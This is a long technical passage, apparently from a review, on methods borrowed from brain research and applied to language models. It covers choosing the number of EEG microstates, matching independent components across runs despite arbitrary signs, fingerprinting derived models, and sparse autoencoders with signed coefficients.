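Since GEV rises as templates are added, researchers need another way to choose K. A common one in EEG is the cross-validation criterion, for which lower is better:

CV = σ² · ((n − 1)/(n − 1 − K))².

Here σ² is the variance that the templates leave unexplained, and n is the number of electrodes. The criterion multiplies this variance by a penalty that grows with K. Despite its name, it doesn't test the templates on new data. Ghosh and colleagues define n as the number of maps, but von Wegner and Laufs describe a correction for the number of electrodes. Only the number of electrodes gives a useful penalty, because with 1,000 maps and K = 4, using the number of maps would give a penalty of just 1.008.

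The same problem arises in a wide neural network, where n is the number of entries in an activation map. With four templates (K = 4), the penalty is about 1.14 for 64 electrodes and about 1.002 for a residual stream with 4,096 entries. To lower the criterion, a fifth template must reduce the unexplained variance by at least 3.4% with 64 electrodes, but only 0.05% with 4,096 entries.

The results of Faremi and colleagues show how this affects the choice of K. They fitted their neural network to 61-electrode recordings from ten people, for every K from 3 to 20, and reported the GEV of the best version at each K. The table multiplies the unexplained share, 1 − GEV, by each penalty. This is only an illustration, since their network isn't modified k-means and they didn't use this criterion.

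| K | Unexplained share | With the penalty for n = 61 | With the penalty for n = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.290 | 0.321 | 0.290 |
| 4 | 0.270 | 0.310 | 0.271 |
| 5 | 0.259 | 0.308 | 0.260 |
| 6 | 0.240 | 0.296 | 0.241 |
| 7 | 0.229 | 0.293 | 0.230 |
| 8 | 0.223 | 0.297 | 0.224 |
| 9 | 0.214 | 0.296 | 0.215 |
| 11 | 0.202 | 0.303 | 0.203 |

With 61 electrodes, the criterion is lowest at K = 7. With 4,096 entries and the same quality of fit, it keeps falling through the last K in the table. EEG researchers face a mild version of this problem, and von Wegner and Laufs repeat the advice to reduce recordings with more than 64 electrodes to fewer channels. One could also compress a network's activations before clustering, but the number of dimensions kept would then determine the penalty, which at K = 4 is 1.32 for 32 dimensions and 1.03 for 256.

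The Krzanowski–Lai criterion looks for a bend in the curve of error against K. Let W(K) be the total spread within clusters, and define

D(K) = (K − 1)^(2/n) W(K − 1) − K^(2/n) W(K).

The best K has the largest value of |D(K)/D(K + 1)|, so adding the Kth template helps much more than adding the next one. Wei and colleagues used a related version that measures the curve's normalised curvature. They tried every K from 3 to 11 and obtained four to six templates for each person and five for the group. In a wide network, the factors K^(2/n) are almost exactly 1, but the ratio can still detect a bend in the curve. It works poorly on a smooth curve, where it divides one small difference by another. Using the unexplained shares of Faremi and colleagues as W gives ratios between 1.8 and 2.0 for K = 4, 6 and 7, which are too close together to single out one K.

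The silhouette compares distances within and between clusters. For each map, let a be its average distance to the other members of its cluster, and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The map's silhouette is (b − a)/max(a, b), and the overall score is the average over all maps. A score near 1 indicates compact, well-separated clusters, while a score near 0 means many maps lie close to a boundary between clusters. If the clustering ignores sign, the distance must too, or opposite maps in the same cluster will appear far apart. Faremi and colleagues report a silhouette of 0.234 at K = 3, 0.229 at K = 4 and 0.157 at K = 20, measured on the compressed maps. Picking the K with the highest silhouette would therefore give three states, the smallest number they tried, while the cross-validation formula gives seven for the same models.

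Lamoš and colleagues found the best K under each of six indices (silhouette, Krzanowski–Lai, Davies–Bouldin, Dunn, gamma and point-biserial) and took the median. Davies–Bouldin compares the spread of clusters with the distance between their templates, and Dunn divides the smallest gap between clusters by the largest cluster diameter. Gamma and point-biserial measure how consistently pairs of maps in the same cluster are closer than pairs in different clusters. The median was five for healthy people and for patients, whether their stimulators were on or off. Taking the median protects against one outlying index, but it can't correct an error that the indices share. Most of them compare distances within and between clusters, so a poorly suited distance measure would affect them together.

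Even with a formal criterion, researchers often have to use judgement to choose the number of templates. For recordings from two-year-olds, Ghosh and colleagues found that the cross-validation curve was flat between five and six templates, and three more runs did not resolve the tie. They chose six because an earlier study of that age had found six, because the layouts matched known microstates more clearly and because GEV was higher. GEV nearly always rises when a template is added, so it can't support six over five. The other two reasons are sensible ways to break a tie, but relying on them means that the result doesn't independently confirm the earlier study. Wei and colleagues instead repeated their analysis with four templates in place of five, and the main differences between people with and without insomnia remained.

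### Are the states discrete?

The microstate model assumes that the brain is in one state at a time and switches quickly to the next. It is based mainly on the observation that the brain's electrical map stays stable for several tens of milliseconds and then changes abruptly (Brunet, Murray and Michel, 2011, *Spatiotemporal Analysis of Multichannel EEG*). Bréchet and Michel (2022), in *EEG Microstates in Altered States of Consciousness*, argue that conscious mental activity is discontinuous and that microstates may be its basic building blocks.

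However, a smooth process can produce the same appearance. Suppose the map follows the formula 5cos(φ)·a + sin(φ)·b, where a and b are layouts of equal strength at right angles, and φ advances steadily through ten cycles per second. The map moves around a long, thin ellipse without jumping. Yet in each half-cycle of 50 milliseconds, it is closer to the axis of a for about 44 milliseconds and closer to that of b for only 6. The layout seems to hold still and then swing quickly to its opposite when the field is weakest. Smoothing with a 30-millisecond minimum would remove the 6-millisecond periods near b and leave a single, unchanging state.

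Mishra, Englitz and Cohen (2020), in *EEG microstates as a continuous phenomenon*, tested the assumption on real recordings by measuring the distances between individual maps and the templates. Distances within a microstate largely overlapped with distances across microstates. When GFP was in its lowest 15%, maps were often equally far from several templates. Separation improved at high GFP but was still rather weak. Limiting the analysis to GFP peaks does not solve this, because some peaks occur while the field is still weak. Mishra and colleagues also found that the maps changed gradually from one microstate to another, and concluded that microstates are better understood as continuous in space and time.

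Another objection is that the states may follow from simple statistics of the signal. Researchers can test this with a surrogate recording that keeps the covariances between electrodes and the rhythm of each electrode but randomises everything else. The surrogate contains no discrete switching, so a result that also appears in it is not evidence of switching. For a large collection of EEG recordings, the microstate properties of such surrogates are largely similar to those of the real data. The non-Markov behaviour that von Wegner and Laufs found does not rule out this explanation, because their artificial sequence preserves only the transition probabilities, and a continuous oscillation would also produce periodic patterns in the labels.

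Microstates can still be a useful summary, because covariances and rhythms reflect real brain activity and can differ between healthy and ill people whether or not the brain switches between states. Wu and colleagues keep the templates but let each moment belong to more than one. For each map, they divide its absolute correlation with each template by the sum of its absolute correlations with all templates, which gives each state's share of the total. They then measure how long a state's share stays above a threshold, such as its median for that person.

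This graded duration was more closely related to Alzheimer's disease or age than the ordinary duration in all 32 combinations of data set and clustering method at their main setting. With four k-means templates, the standardised difference between one group of patients and healthy people was 0.87 for ordinary duration and 1.78 for graded duration. Predictions for individuals improved much less. When Wu and colleagues used sets of graded measures to classify people by diagnosis or age group, balanced accuracy rose by 0.7 to 5.1 percentage points over ordinary labels. The results support the view that forcing each map into one state discards useful information. That view fits the findings of Mishra and colleagues better than the original model does.

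### Language-model activations treated as EEG

Ugail and Howard (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, applied EEG preprocessing to GPT-2-medium, a language model with 24 layers. They had the model generate 256 tokens at a time and recorded 32 randomly chosen entries of the residual stream at each of four layers, treating the 128 entries as electrodes. For each entry, they subtracted its mean over the tokens and divided by its standard deviation. They did not cluster the resulting maps or look for templates, so they did not identify recurring states.

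Instead, Ugail and Howard combined two measures from brain research into a single index. The first estimates how strongly an entry's values depend on earlier ones. For the second, they isolated slow fluctuations of 0.05 to 0.15 cycles per token, estimated each entry's phase, and measured how much the agreement between phases varied over the text. The index averaged 0.41 when the model answered prompts that called for reasoning, −0.19 when it answered them with very random word choices, and −0.58 when it repeated a phrase.

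The test statistics that Ugail and Howard report don't match their averages and standard errors. Those figures imply a t value of about 7.9 for the difference between reasoning and repetition, but the paper gives 2.48 and says the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. For the comparison of all five conditions, the same figures imply an F value of about 23, but the paper gives 3.75. The order of the conditions may still be right, but the strength of the evidence is unclear until this discrepancy is resolved. The conditions also differ in how varied and repetitive the text is, as Ugail and Howard acknowledge, so the index may reflect the output rather than anything specific to reasoning.

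The phase measure also depends on signs. Reversing the sign of one entry shifts its phase by half a cycle, which changes its agreement with the others. According to Sweeney's analysis, the coordinates in GPT-2 can only flip all together, which leaves the agreement between phases unchanged. But in an RMSNorm model such as Llama 2, each coordinate's sign is arbitrary, so two equivalent versions of the same model could get different values of the index.

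A full microstate analysis of a language model would raise further problems. The squared weighting would give the most influence to tokens with the longest vectors, and a few outsized coordinates could determine both the length and direction of those vectors. Smoothing would also be hard to justify. Electrodes sample a continuous voltage many times within each state, so a very short segment may well be noise. But neighbouring tokens can be as different as a name and a comma, so a state that lasts one token may correctly describe what the network is doing.

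## Independent components: matching patterns across runs and models

Microstate analysis assigns each activation map to one template, whereas independent component analysis (ICA) describes each map as a weighted sum of several patterns. Researchers use ICA on fMRI recordings to find functional networks, sets of brain regions that become active together. Since 2025, one group has applied it to language models for the same purpose. Anyone who runs ICA twice, or on two models, then has to work out which components correspond. The components' signs can't be used to match them because ICA leaves the signs arbitrary.

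### How ICA separates a mixture

*Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* (2026) explains ICA with microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of all the sound sources, and ICA tries to recover the sources from the recordings alone. For a neural network, let X be a table with one row per neuron and one column per token. ICA writes it as

X = AS.

Each column of A is a pattern over the neurons, and the corresponding row of S gives that pattern's score on every token.

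PCA also produces patterns and scores, and its scores are uncorrelated. But once the scores are scaled to equal variance, they remain uncorrelated under any rotation, so correlation can't identify the original sources. ICA looks for the rotation that makes the scores as independent as possible. Mixtures of independent variables tend toward the bell-shaped normal distribution, so ICA searches for the directions whose scores look least normal, as Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023) explain in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*.

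For example, suppose two independent sources each take the values 1 and −1 equally often. For scores with mean 0 and variance 1, excess kurtosis is the average fourth power minus 3, and it is zero for a normal distribution. Each source has an excess kurtosis of −2. Their sum divided by √2 has an excess kurtosis of −1, so by this measure mixing has moved it halfway to normal. Rotating the mixture back to the sources restores the value of −2.

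*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that classical ICA assumes as many sources as dimensions, but researchers expect a language model's activations to contain more features than dimensions. ICA also assumes that the sources are independent, and the features may not be.

### Sign, scale and order

A component with pattern a and score s contributes a·s to the activation map. As with principal components, reversing the signs of both a and s leaves this product unchanged, and so does doubling a and halving s. The order of the components doesn't matter either, because the map is the sum of these products. Researchers usually settle the scale by giving every row of S a variance of 1, but this leaves the sign arbitrary because −s has the same variance as s.

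Independence can't determine a component's sign, because if one score is independent of another, so is its negative. FastICA, the most common algorithm, typically measures departure from normality with the function log cosh(u), which has the same value at u and −u. The algorithm starts from random directions, so the sign it reaches is random.

Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, explicitly address the arbitrary sign of components. They fitted ICA to a million activation maps per layer from each of three small language models. One component in GPT-2 Small responds to the word "after". It scored −22.4 on that word in a sentence about playing outside after finishing homework, and −1.0 when they replaced "after" with "when". The large negative score means the component is strongly active, and another run could just as well give 22.4.

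Liu and Han therefore label the two sides of a component separately where necessary. In a random sample of 150 components, annotators examined the side with the strongest score and found a usable label for 142. When Liu and Han fed the scores to a classifier, they split each score s into max(s, 0) and max(−s, 0). Reversing the component only swaps these two numbers, so the classifier has the same information either way.

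### Functional networks in language models

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, treated a model's neurons as the small volumes of brain tissue that fMRI measures, and its tokens as moments in time. Their "neurons" are the numbers that each layer's feed-forward block adds to the residual stream, so GPT-2 has 9,216. They extracted ten template networks from a pool of news, encyclopedia, mathematics and code texts, then ran ICA again on individual texts. They applied a threshold to each component to get a set of neurons, and counted a network as similar to a template if the neurons they shared made up more than 20% of all the neurons in the two sets combined.

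Liu and colleagues' counts add up to 2,716 matches for GPT-2, 648 for Qwen2.5-3B and 19 for ChatGLM3-6B. The researchers suggest that larger models divide their functions more finely, so ten components are too few. The counts would also fall if the components were less reproducible in larger models.

Switching off some of these networks greatly reduced accuracy. A GPT-2 model trained to classify news articles was normally 86.1% accurate. Its accuracy fell to 57.5% without the 36 neurons of one network, but only to 85.4% without the 37 neurons of another. Removing all ten networks, less than 2% of the neurons, lowered it to 55.6%. When Liu and colleagues switched off a random 15% of neurons instead, accuracy was 84.9%.

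This shows that the selected neurons matter, but random neurons are a weak comparison. High-variance neurons tend to have large entries in A, so the threshold may mainly select them. A stronger control would switch off the same number of high-variance neurons, chosen without ICA.

The larger models' results are harder to interpret. Qwen2.5-3B fell from 84.4% to zero on a two-choice sentiment test, where guessing would score about 50%. It had presumably stopped giving usable answers, which would be a general breakdown rather than the loss of one function.

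Liu and colleagues also did the reverse, keeping only the neurons in the extracted networks. GPT-2 still classified 84.6% of the news articles correctly with 830 of its 9,216 neurons, taken from 128 components. Some other results are weak evidence of what the networks do. On a test of whether sentences are grammatical, Qwen2.5-3B and ChatGLM3-6B both scored exactly 69.13% with 64 components and with every larger number tried. Two different models would be unlikely to match so exactly unless each gave a single fixed answer to every question.

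Liu, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Large Language Models by Identifying and Preserving Functional Networks*, used the idea to shrink models. They used canonical ICA, an fMRI method that reduces the data with PCA, then looks for patterns that are independent across neurons instead of across time. They divided 3,200 texts into groups of 40 and extracted 128 components per layer from each group. They kept any neuron that belonged to a network in any group, so they didn't need to match components between runs.

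With 20% of Vicuna-7B pruned, the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 16.4, compared with 16.7 for a competing method, FLAP, without its correction term. At 30%, FLAP did better, with 24.8 against 26.0. Liu and colleagues also used perplexity to choose the number of components. In a smaller test, it was 22.3 with 10 components, 18.9 with 128, 18.5 with 256 and 20.2 with 512. They suspect that the algorithm failed to converge with 512.

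Neither paper discusses sign, though it can affect which neurons pass the threshold. Suppose a component's pattern is (3, −4, 0.5) and the threshold is 2. A threshold on signed values selects only the first neuron, or only the second if the component's sign is flipped. Thresholding the absolute values selects both neurons whichever sign the component has.

### Fingerprinting a model

*FNF* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) uses functional networks to test whether one model derives from another. It runs both models on the same ten texts, extracts 64 components from each model with canonical ICA, and turns each component into a network, which is a set of neurons. It then averages the activity of each network's neurons at every token to get a time course. For every pair of networks, one from each model, it correlates the two time courses by rank (Spearman correlation) and averages the result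 over the texts. The fingerprint score is the largest value in the resulting 64 × 64 table.

Llama-2-7B and its chat version scored 0.95 against each other. Llemma, which had changed much more through further training on 700 billion tokens, scored 0.83 against the chat version. Amber and OpenLLaMA, which have the same architecture but were trained from scratch, scored 0.30 and 0.21.

The gap between related and unrelated models is sometimes much smaller. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.46 with the 1.5B model of its own family and 0.38 with the unrelated LLaMA3-8B. Scores also depend on the number of components. ChatGLM2 and ChatGLM3, which are related, scored only 0.32 with 10 components but 0.58 with 64, so a cutoff chosen for one number of components may fail for another.

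Liu and colleagues take the largest signed correlation, without one-to-one matching, and again they don't discuss sign. A time course is an average of neuron activity, not an ICA score, so reversing a component doesn't simply reverse its time course, but it can change which neurons enter the average. Thresholding by absolute value would avoid that, but it could combine neurons whose activity moves in opposite directions and partly cancels.

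In the same paper, Liu and colleagues got clearer results by applying the neuron sets from Llama-2-7B-chat directly to the other models and averaging the correlations over all 64 networks. The averages for four models derived from Llama 2 ranged from 0.32 to 0.89, while those for Amber and OpenLLaMA were within 0.005 of zero. Fixing the pairs in advance removes the need to search for the best match, but it only works when the two models' neurons correspond by position.

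### Matching by absolute correlation

When the pairs aren't known in advance, the matching has to allow for arbitrary signs. Suppose two runs of ICA on the same data each produce three components, and their scores have these correlations:

| | Run B, 1 | Run B, 2 | Run B, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A, 1 | −0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Run A, 2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Run A, 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.6 |

Matching by signed correlation pairs A1 with B3, A2 with B2 and A3 with B1. The total is 0.1 + 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.9, the highest of the six possible arrangements. Yet it avoids the two strong negative correlations, which probably mark the same components with opposite signs. The following procedure finds them:

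1. Correlate every component in one run with every component in the other.
2. Take the absolute values.
3. Use Hungarian matching, an algorithm that finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total.
4. Reverse one member of each pair whose original correlation was negative.

The absolute values on the diagonal add up to 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.6 = 2.2, and no other pairing totals more than 1.5. The procedure therefore pairs A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, then reverses B1 and B3. Reversing a component changes the sign of both its pattern and its scores, so the reconstruction of the data stays the same.

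Greedy matching is simpler than Hungarian matching. It repeatedly takes the highest remaining correlation, but an early choice can force a bad one later. If the rows of a correlation table are (0.9, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.1), greedy matching takes 0.9 and is left with 0.1, for a total of 1.0. Hungarian matching takes the two 0.8s, for a total of 1.6. Hungarian matching can also match clusters to known states, using overlap counts instead of correlations.

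### Fixing the sign once

Another approach sets the sign of every component by a rule before matching. Yamagiwa and colleagues did this for word embeddings, the vectors that represent words, in seven languages. They ran ICA separately on each language and reversed any component whose scores had negative skewness, so that the longer tail was always positive. They paired components greedily by signed correlation, using translated words to link the languages. The matched components had clearly positive correlations, while most other pairs had correlations close to zero. *Axis Tour* (2024) uses the same sign rule.

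As with the software conventions for principal components, a small change in the data can reverse the answer that each rule gives:

| Rule | When it is unstable |
|---|---|
| Make the pattern's largest entry positive | Two entries with opposite signs are almost equally large, as in (0.70, −0.69) |
| Make the skewness of the scores positive | The scores are nearly symmetric, or a few extreme tokens decide the result |
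| Point the pattern toward most of the data | The data are nearly balanced between the two sides |
| Give a labelled anchor a positive score | The component barely responds to the anchor |

Skewness worked well for the word embeddings because most components were strongly lopsided. In all seven languages, at least half of the components had a skewness above 1. But skewness depends on cubed scores, so one token with a score of 10 can outweigh 124 tokens with scores of −2.

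Bro, Acar and Kolda proposed the third rule in 2008 for the singular value decomposition, a method closely related to PCA. The rule is to square each data point's projection onto the pattern, keep the projection's original sign, and add up the results. If the total is negative, the pattern is reversed. The token with a score of 10 then outweighs only 24 tokens at −2, so this rule is less sensitive to outliers than skewness. The total can still be close to zero, especially if the analyst has centred the data.

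An anchor is a set of examples chosen to define a component's positive side. For Liu and Han's component, it could be sentences containing "after". Unlike the other rules, an anchor gives the sign a meaning, but a model with hundreds of components needs many anchors. If the only goal is to match two runs, absolute correlation avoids these problems because it ignores sign.

### Components that recur across runs

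Matching two runs doesn't show whether a component would appear in a third. Icasso, a software package by Himberg and Hyvärinen, runs ICA many times from different random starts, on resampled versions of the data, or both. It then clusters the components from all the runs by the absolute value of their correlation, so a component and its sign-flipped copy end up in the same cluster.

Icasso rates each cluster by its members' average similarity to each other minus their average similarity to components outside the cluster. A reliable component should form a tight cluster with about one member from each run. Icasso represents each cluster by the member most similar to the others, because members with opposite signs would cancel in an average. Random starts show only whether the algorithm keeps finding the same answer, while resampling the data also shows whether the answer depends on particular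 data points.

Agreement between runs doesn't prove that a component reflects a real source. Yamagiwa and colleagues note that a search for non-normal directions can find structure that isn't statistically significant, particularly when there are many dimensions relative to the number of samples. Their data had 300 dimensions and 50,000 words, but Liu and colleagues' analyses of single texts had far fewer tokens than neurons.

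### Sign flips between whole networks

Comparing two networks adds another ambiguity because individual neurons, such as tanh units, may also differ in sign. The order of units within a layer is arbitrary too, so a layer with h tanh units has 2ʰ · h! equivalent versions, or 48 for three units.

Suppose network A represents two inputs as (0.8, 0.3) and (0.5, −0.4), and network B is the same except that its first unit has the opposite sign. B then represents them as (−0.8, 0.3) and (−0.5, −0.4). The two representations of the first input have a cosine similarity of −0.75, although the networks compute the same function. Taking the absolute value gives 0.75 instead of 1, because it only corrects for a sign change in the whole vector, and here only one coordinate has changed sign.

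One solution is to align the units first with the matching procedure above, using the activity of individual units on shared inputs instead of component scores. Another is to compare only relations within each network, such as the inner product of the two inputs' maps, which is 0.28 in both A and B.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses this property. Linear CKA subtracts each network's mean map over inputs, then computes the inner product between the maps for every pair of inputs. The score is the cosine similarity between the two networks' tables of inner products, so flipping or reordering units doesn't change it.

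The fingerprint score doesn't have this protection. Suppose a functional network contains two neurons whose activity on three tokens is (2, 0, 1) and (1, 2, 0). Their average is (1.5, 1, 0.5). If a disguised copy of the model flips the sign of the second neuron, the average becomes (0.5, −1, 0.5), which has zero correlation with the original. Sweeney's analysis implies that this disguise is possible in Llama 2, an RMSNorm model. Liu and colleagues tested reordered and rescaled models, which scored at least 0.98, but did not test sign flips.

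CKA would withstand that disguise, but it distinguished related from unrelated models poorly in the tests. It gave a similarity score of 0.91 for ChatGLM2 and LLaMA3-8B, which are unrelated, but only 0.001 for Vicuna and a heavily pruned copy of it.

### The cost of ignoring sign

Taking absolute values makes unrelated components look more similar because positive and negative correlations no longer cancel. With 100 independent tokens, chance correlations average zero with a standard deviation of about 0.1, but their absolute values average 0.08. Choosing the best of ten possible partners raises that average to about 0.19, compared with 0.15 if the correlation must be positive.

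Searching through more candidates further raises the similarity expected by chance. Liu and Han compared their components with the directions in sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks trained to rebuild each activation map from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. They report each component's best match, meaning its largest absolute cosine similarity with any direction in the dictionary. In GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, a random direction would have a best match of about 0.15 among 30,000 random directions. A typical component in their sample had a best match of 0.44, but the worst-matched one had only 0.10.

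The fingerprint score is the largest of 4,096 correlations. If the time courses were unrelated and each of the ten texts had 100 independent tokens, that maximum would still be about 0.11. The unrelated models scored between 0.17 and 0.38. Their scores may be higher partly because neighbouring tokens aren't independent and partly because both models respond to the same features of the text.

A permutation test can estimate the chance level for the actual data. The analyst breaks the link between the two sets of time courses, for example by shifting one set by a random number of tokens and moving the values that run off the end to the beginning. Shuffling tokens individually would destroy the similarity between neighbouring tokens and make the chance level look too low. After each shift, the analyst repeats the whole procedure, including the absolute values and the matching, and records the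 total similarity. If none of 999 shifted versions reaches the original total, the p-value is 1/1,000.

Recalculating the correlations only for the pairs already chosen would not be enough, because those pairs were the best of many. Even a correct test shows only that the components respond to the same text, which can also happen in independently trained models. A model can be shown to derive from another only if its score exceeds those of unrelated models such as Amber and OpenLLaMA.

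## Opposite concepts on one direction: when the sign carries meaning

ICA gives every component a score that can be positive or negative, but most of the SAEs that researchers fit to language models don't allow negative coefficients. An SAE rebuilds an activation map x as

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

where the vectors d are the entries of its dictionary, b is a fixed offset, and most of the coefficients z are zero. The encoder, which computes the coefficients, usually ends in a function such as ReLU that never outputs a negative number. A concept with two opposite ends then generally needs two entries.

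Suppose that d has length one, the offset is zero, and two activation maps are 2d and −1.5d. The entry d reconstructs the first map exactly with a coefficient of 2. The second map would need a coefficient of −1.5, which a non-negative SAE does not allow. The best allowed coefficient is zero, which leaves a squared error of 2.25. To reconstruct the second map exactly, the SAE needs another entry, −d, with a coefficient of 1.5.

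| Method | Result for 2d | Result for −1.5d |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-blind clustering | cluster d | cluster d |
| Non-negative dictionary with entries d and −d | 2 and 0 | 0 and 1.5 |
| Signed dictionary with entry d | 2 | −1.5 |

Sign-blind clustering and a signed dictionary both represent two opposite maps with one axis. The cluster label discards the sign, so it stays the same when the network moves from one end of the axis to the other. The signed dictionary keeps the sign in the coefficient. Diametrical clustering is the case where each pattern uses only one atom, and it keeps the sign only if the researcher records the coefficients as well as the labels.

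In a signed dictionary, as in PCA and ICA, which end of an axis counts as positive is a convention. A non-negative dictionary doesn't have this ambiguity, because non-negative multiples of −d can't rebuild 2d. Researchers who match entries between two trained dictionaries should therefore use absolute cosine similarity if the dictionaries are signed and ordinary cosine similarity if they are non-negative.

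### When one non-negative entry is enough

The offset can get around the restriction. If b is −1.5d, the two maps lie at distances 3.5 and 0 from it in the direction of d, so one non-negative entry can rebuild both. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, worked out when this solution is better. He studied an idealised SAE trained to minimise the squared error plus a penalty on the sum of the coefficients, for data that vary along a single direction.

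The answer depends on where most of the data lie. Suppose one token is at 2, one is at −1.5 and eight are at 0. With an offset of 0 and a pair of opposite entries, the coefficients add up to 3.5. With an offset of −1.5 and a single entry, they add up to 15.5, mostly because the eight tokens at 0 each need a coefficient of 1.5. If instead eight tokens are at −1.5, one is at 0 and one is at 2, the single entry with an offset of −1.5 gives a total of 5, while the pair with an offset of 0 gives 14.

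The sum of the coefficients is the sum of the distances from the offset, which is smallest when the offset is the median. If more than half the tokens share the lowest value, that value is the median, all the other tokens lie on one side of it, and one entry is enough. Otherwise the best solution is usually an opposite pair. This threshold of one half holds when the penalty is small. Dorrell proved that two entries are always enough in this setting, even if some tokens form a separate clump far from the rest.

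This result concerns features that are usually at their minimum, such as one that is zero on most tokens and positive on a few. A two-ended concept such as gender might also be zero on most tokens, but its median of zero has tokens on both sides, so a non-negative SAE still does best with two entries.

The theory helps to explain a finding by Sun and colleagues (2025), which Dorrell describes. SAEs trained on the residual stream of Google's language model Gemma 2 learned some entries that were active on 10% to 50% of tokens. These entries formed opposite pairs in SAEs with non-negative coefficients, but the pairs disappeared when the SAE allowed negative coefficients. If the offset is at the median, at most half the tokens can lie on either side, which would explain why none of these entries was active more than half the time. However, the theory matches these SAEs only approximately, because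 they limited how many coefficients were active instead of penalising their sum.

### Dictionaries with signed coefficients

*AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) dropped the restriction. It modified TopK, a common type of SAE that computes a score for every entry, keeps the k highest and sets the rest to zero. AbsTopK instead keeps the k scores with the largest absolute values, along with their signs. If the scores are 3, −4, 0.5 and 1 and k is 2, TopK keeps 3 and 1, while AbsTopK keeps 3 and −4. One entry in a trained AbsTopK dictionary had a positive coefficient for "man" and a negative one for "woman" in otherwise identical sentences.

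Zhu and colleagues compared AbsTopK with TopK and with JumpReLU, which keeps every score above a threshold. They trained all three on two layers each of GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. AbsTopK rebuilt the activation maps more accurately in most settings. On six further tests, it was best in 40 of the 48 comparisons, tied in one and lost seven. These results are more mixed than their claim that AbsTopK was better across the whole set of tests.

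Its advantage was clearest on two tests of whether removing a few entries removes one concept and spares others. It won all 16 comparisons on those tests. In one layer of Qwen3-4B, for example, it scored 0.35 on removing a misleading correlation between gender and profession, compared with 0.26 for TopK and 0.28 for JumpReLU.

Zhu and colleagues also used the dictionaries for steering, or editing activations to change a model's behaviour. They compared AbsTopK with a supervised method, difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activation map of one labelled group of examples from that of another. On HarmBench, a test of how well a model resists harmful requests, AbsTopK raised Qwen3-4B's score from 17.0 to 81.3 at layer 18, and difference-in-means raised it to 80.6. Difference-in-means scored slightly higher at the other three layers tested across Qwen3-4B and Gemma.

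Comparing dictionaries of equal size gives AbsTopK an advantage. A signed dictionary with 1,000 entries can represent everything that a non-negative dictionary with 2,000 entries in opposite pairs can. AbsTopK should therefore reconstruct activation maps better than a non-negative dictionary of the same size, even if few concepts have opposites.

*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) made a stricter comparison by giving the signed dictionary half as many entries. Its encoder measures how far an activation map lies along each entry's direction. The coefficient is positive above an upper threshold, negative below a lower one, and zero in between. A separate calculation sets the coefficient's size, so the training penalty that keeps most entries inactive doesn't also shrink the active ones. Earlier "gated" SAEs also separate these two steps but allow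 only positive coefficients.

If a share p of a model's features come in exact opposite pairs, a signed dictionary needs only 1 − p/2 times as many entries as an unsigned one. If p is 20%, it needs 10% fewer. An unsigned dictionary that uses all its entries can therefore be halved without loss only if every feature has an exact opposite.

Wieciech and colleagues trained signed dictionaries with 16,384 entries and non-negative gated dictionaries with 32,768, at three places in each of two models, Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. With about 64 entries active per token, the signed dictionaries explained about as much of the variance as the gated ones, from 0.8 percentage points less to 2.2 points more. Their share of dead entries, which are never active, was 35 to 82 percentage points lower.

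Dead entries weaken this comparison. At one matched level of performance on the output of Pythia's feed-forward block, 73.2% of the larger dictionary's entries were dead, compared with 0.4% of the smaller one's. That left about 8,800 working entries in the larger dictionary and 16,300 in the smaller. The result shows that the signed SAE used a much larger share of its entries, but not that it can match the other's performance with half as many working entries.

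When both dictionaries had 16,384 entries, the signed one explained 1.3 to 1.7 percentage points more variance on feed-forward outputs and slightly less on attention outputs. The two were almost equal on the residual stream. Signed training was less stable. On SmolLM3-3B's residual stream, the full-width signed SAE repeatedly collapsed, and its worst reconstructions were much less accurate than predicting the average map. Resetting the thresholds of dead entries during training stopped the collapses.

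### Opposite signs without opposite meanings

The example of "man" and "woman" suggests that the two signs of an entry represent opposite concepts. Wieciech and colleagues tested this with a blinded audit of 150 entries that were active with both signs. For each entry, two language model judges read text excerpts from both sides, described each side, and then classified the relation between them.

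The judges agreed that the two sides were clear opposites for only 2 of the 135 entries on which they reached a consensus. One of these entries separated concrete, countable nouns from abstract plurals. The judges classified the two sides as unrelated concepts for 64% of the entries, almost the same as the 65% for sides drawn at random from different entries. The figures were similar for AbsTopK entries (59%) and for nearly opposite pairs in non-negative SAEs (63%).

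The judges correctly classified the four obvious opposites included as a check, but their agreement was only moderate. When both sets of excerpts came from the same side of an entry, they recognised a relation in just 75% of cases. That error rate still can't explain why real entries scored about the same as random pairings.

The training objective helps explain the result. It rewards accurate reconstruction, so an SAE can save space by putting two unrelated concepts on one axis if they rarely occur together. Wieciech and colleagues calculated the loss for two equally common concepts that never occur together. If the cosine similarity c of their directions is zero or negative, the best shared axis loses a fraction (1 + c)/2 of their squared strength. The loss is zero for exact opposites and half for directions at right angles. At a cosine of −0.6 it is only 20%, which may be worth accepting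 when entries are scarce.

The two signs had opposite effects on the models' output. Wieciech and colleagues set an entry to a strongly positive value, then to a strongly negative one, and recorded how each edit changed the probabilities of all possible next tokens. Their opposition score was the negative of the correlation between the two sets of changes, so 1 means exactly opposite effects. The signed entries averaged 0.83. Edits of equal size along random directions scored between −0.35 and −0.49, because the positive and negative edits disrupted the model in similar ways. Nearly opposite pairs in non-negative SAEs also scored below zero.

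A researcher can therefore tell from an entry's sign which way the entry pushes the model's predictions, but the positive and negative sides need separate labels, as with independent components.

### Reading signs without a dictionary

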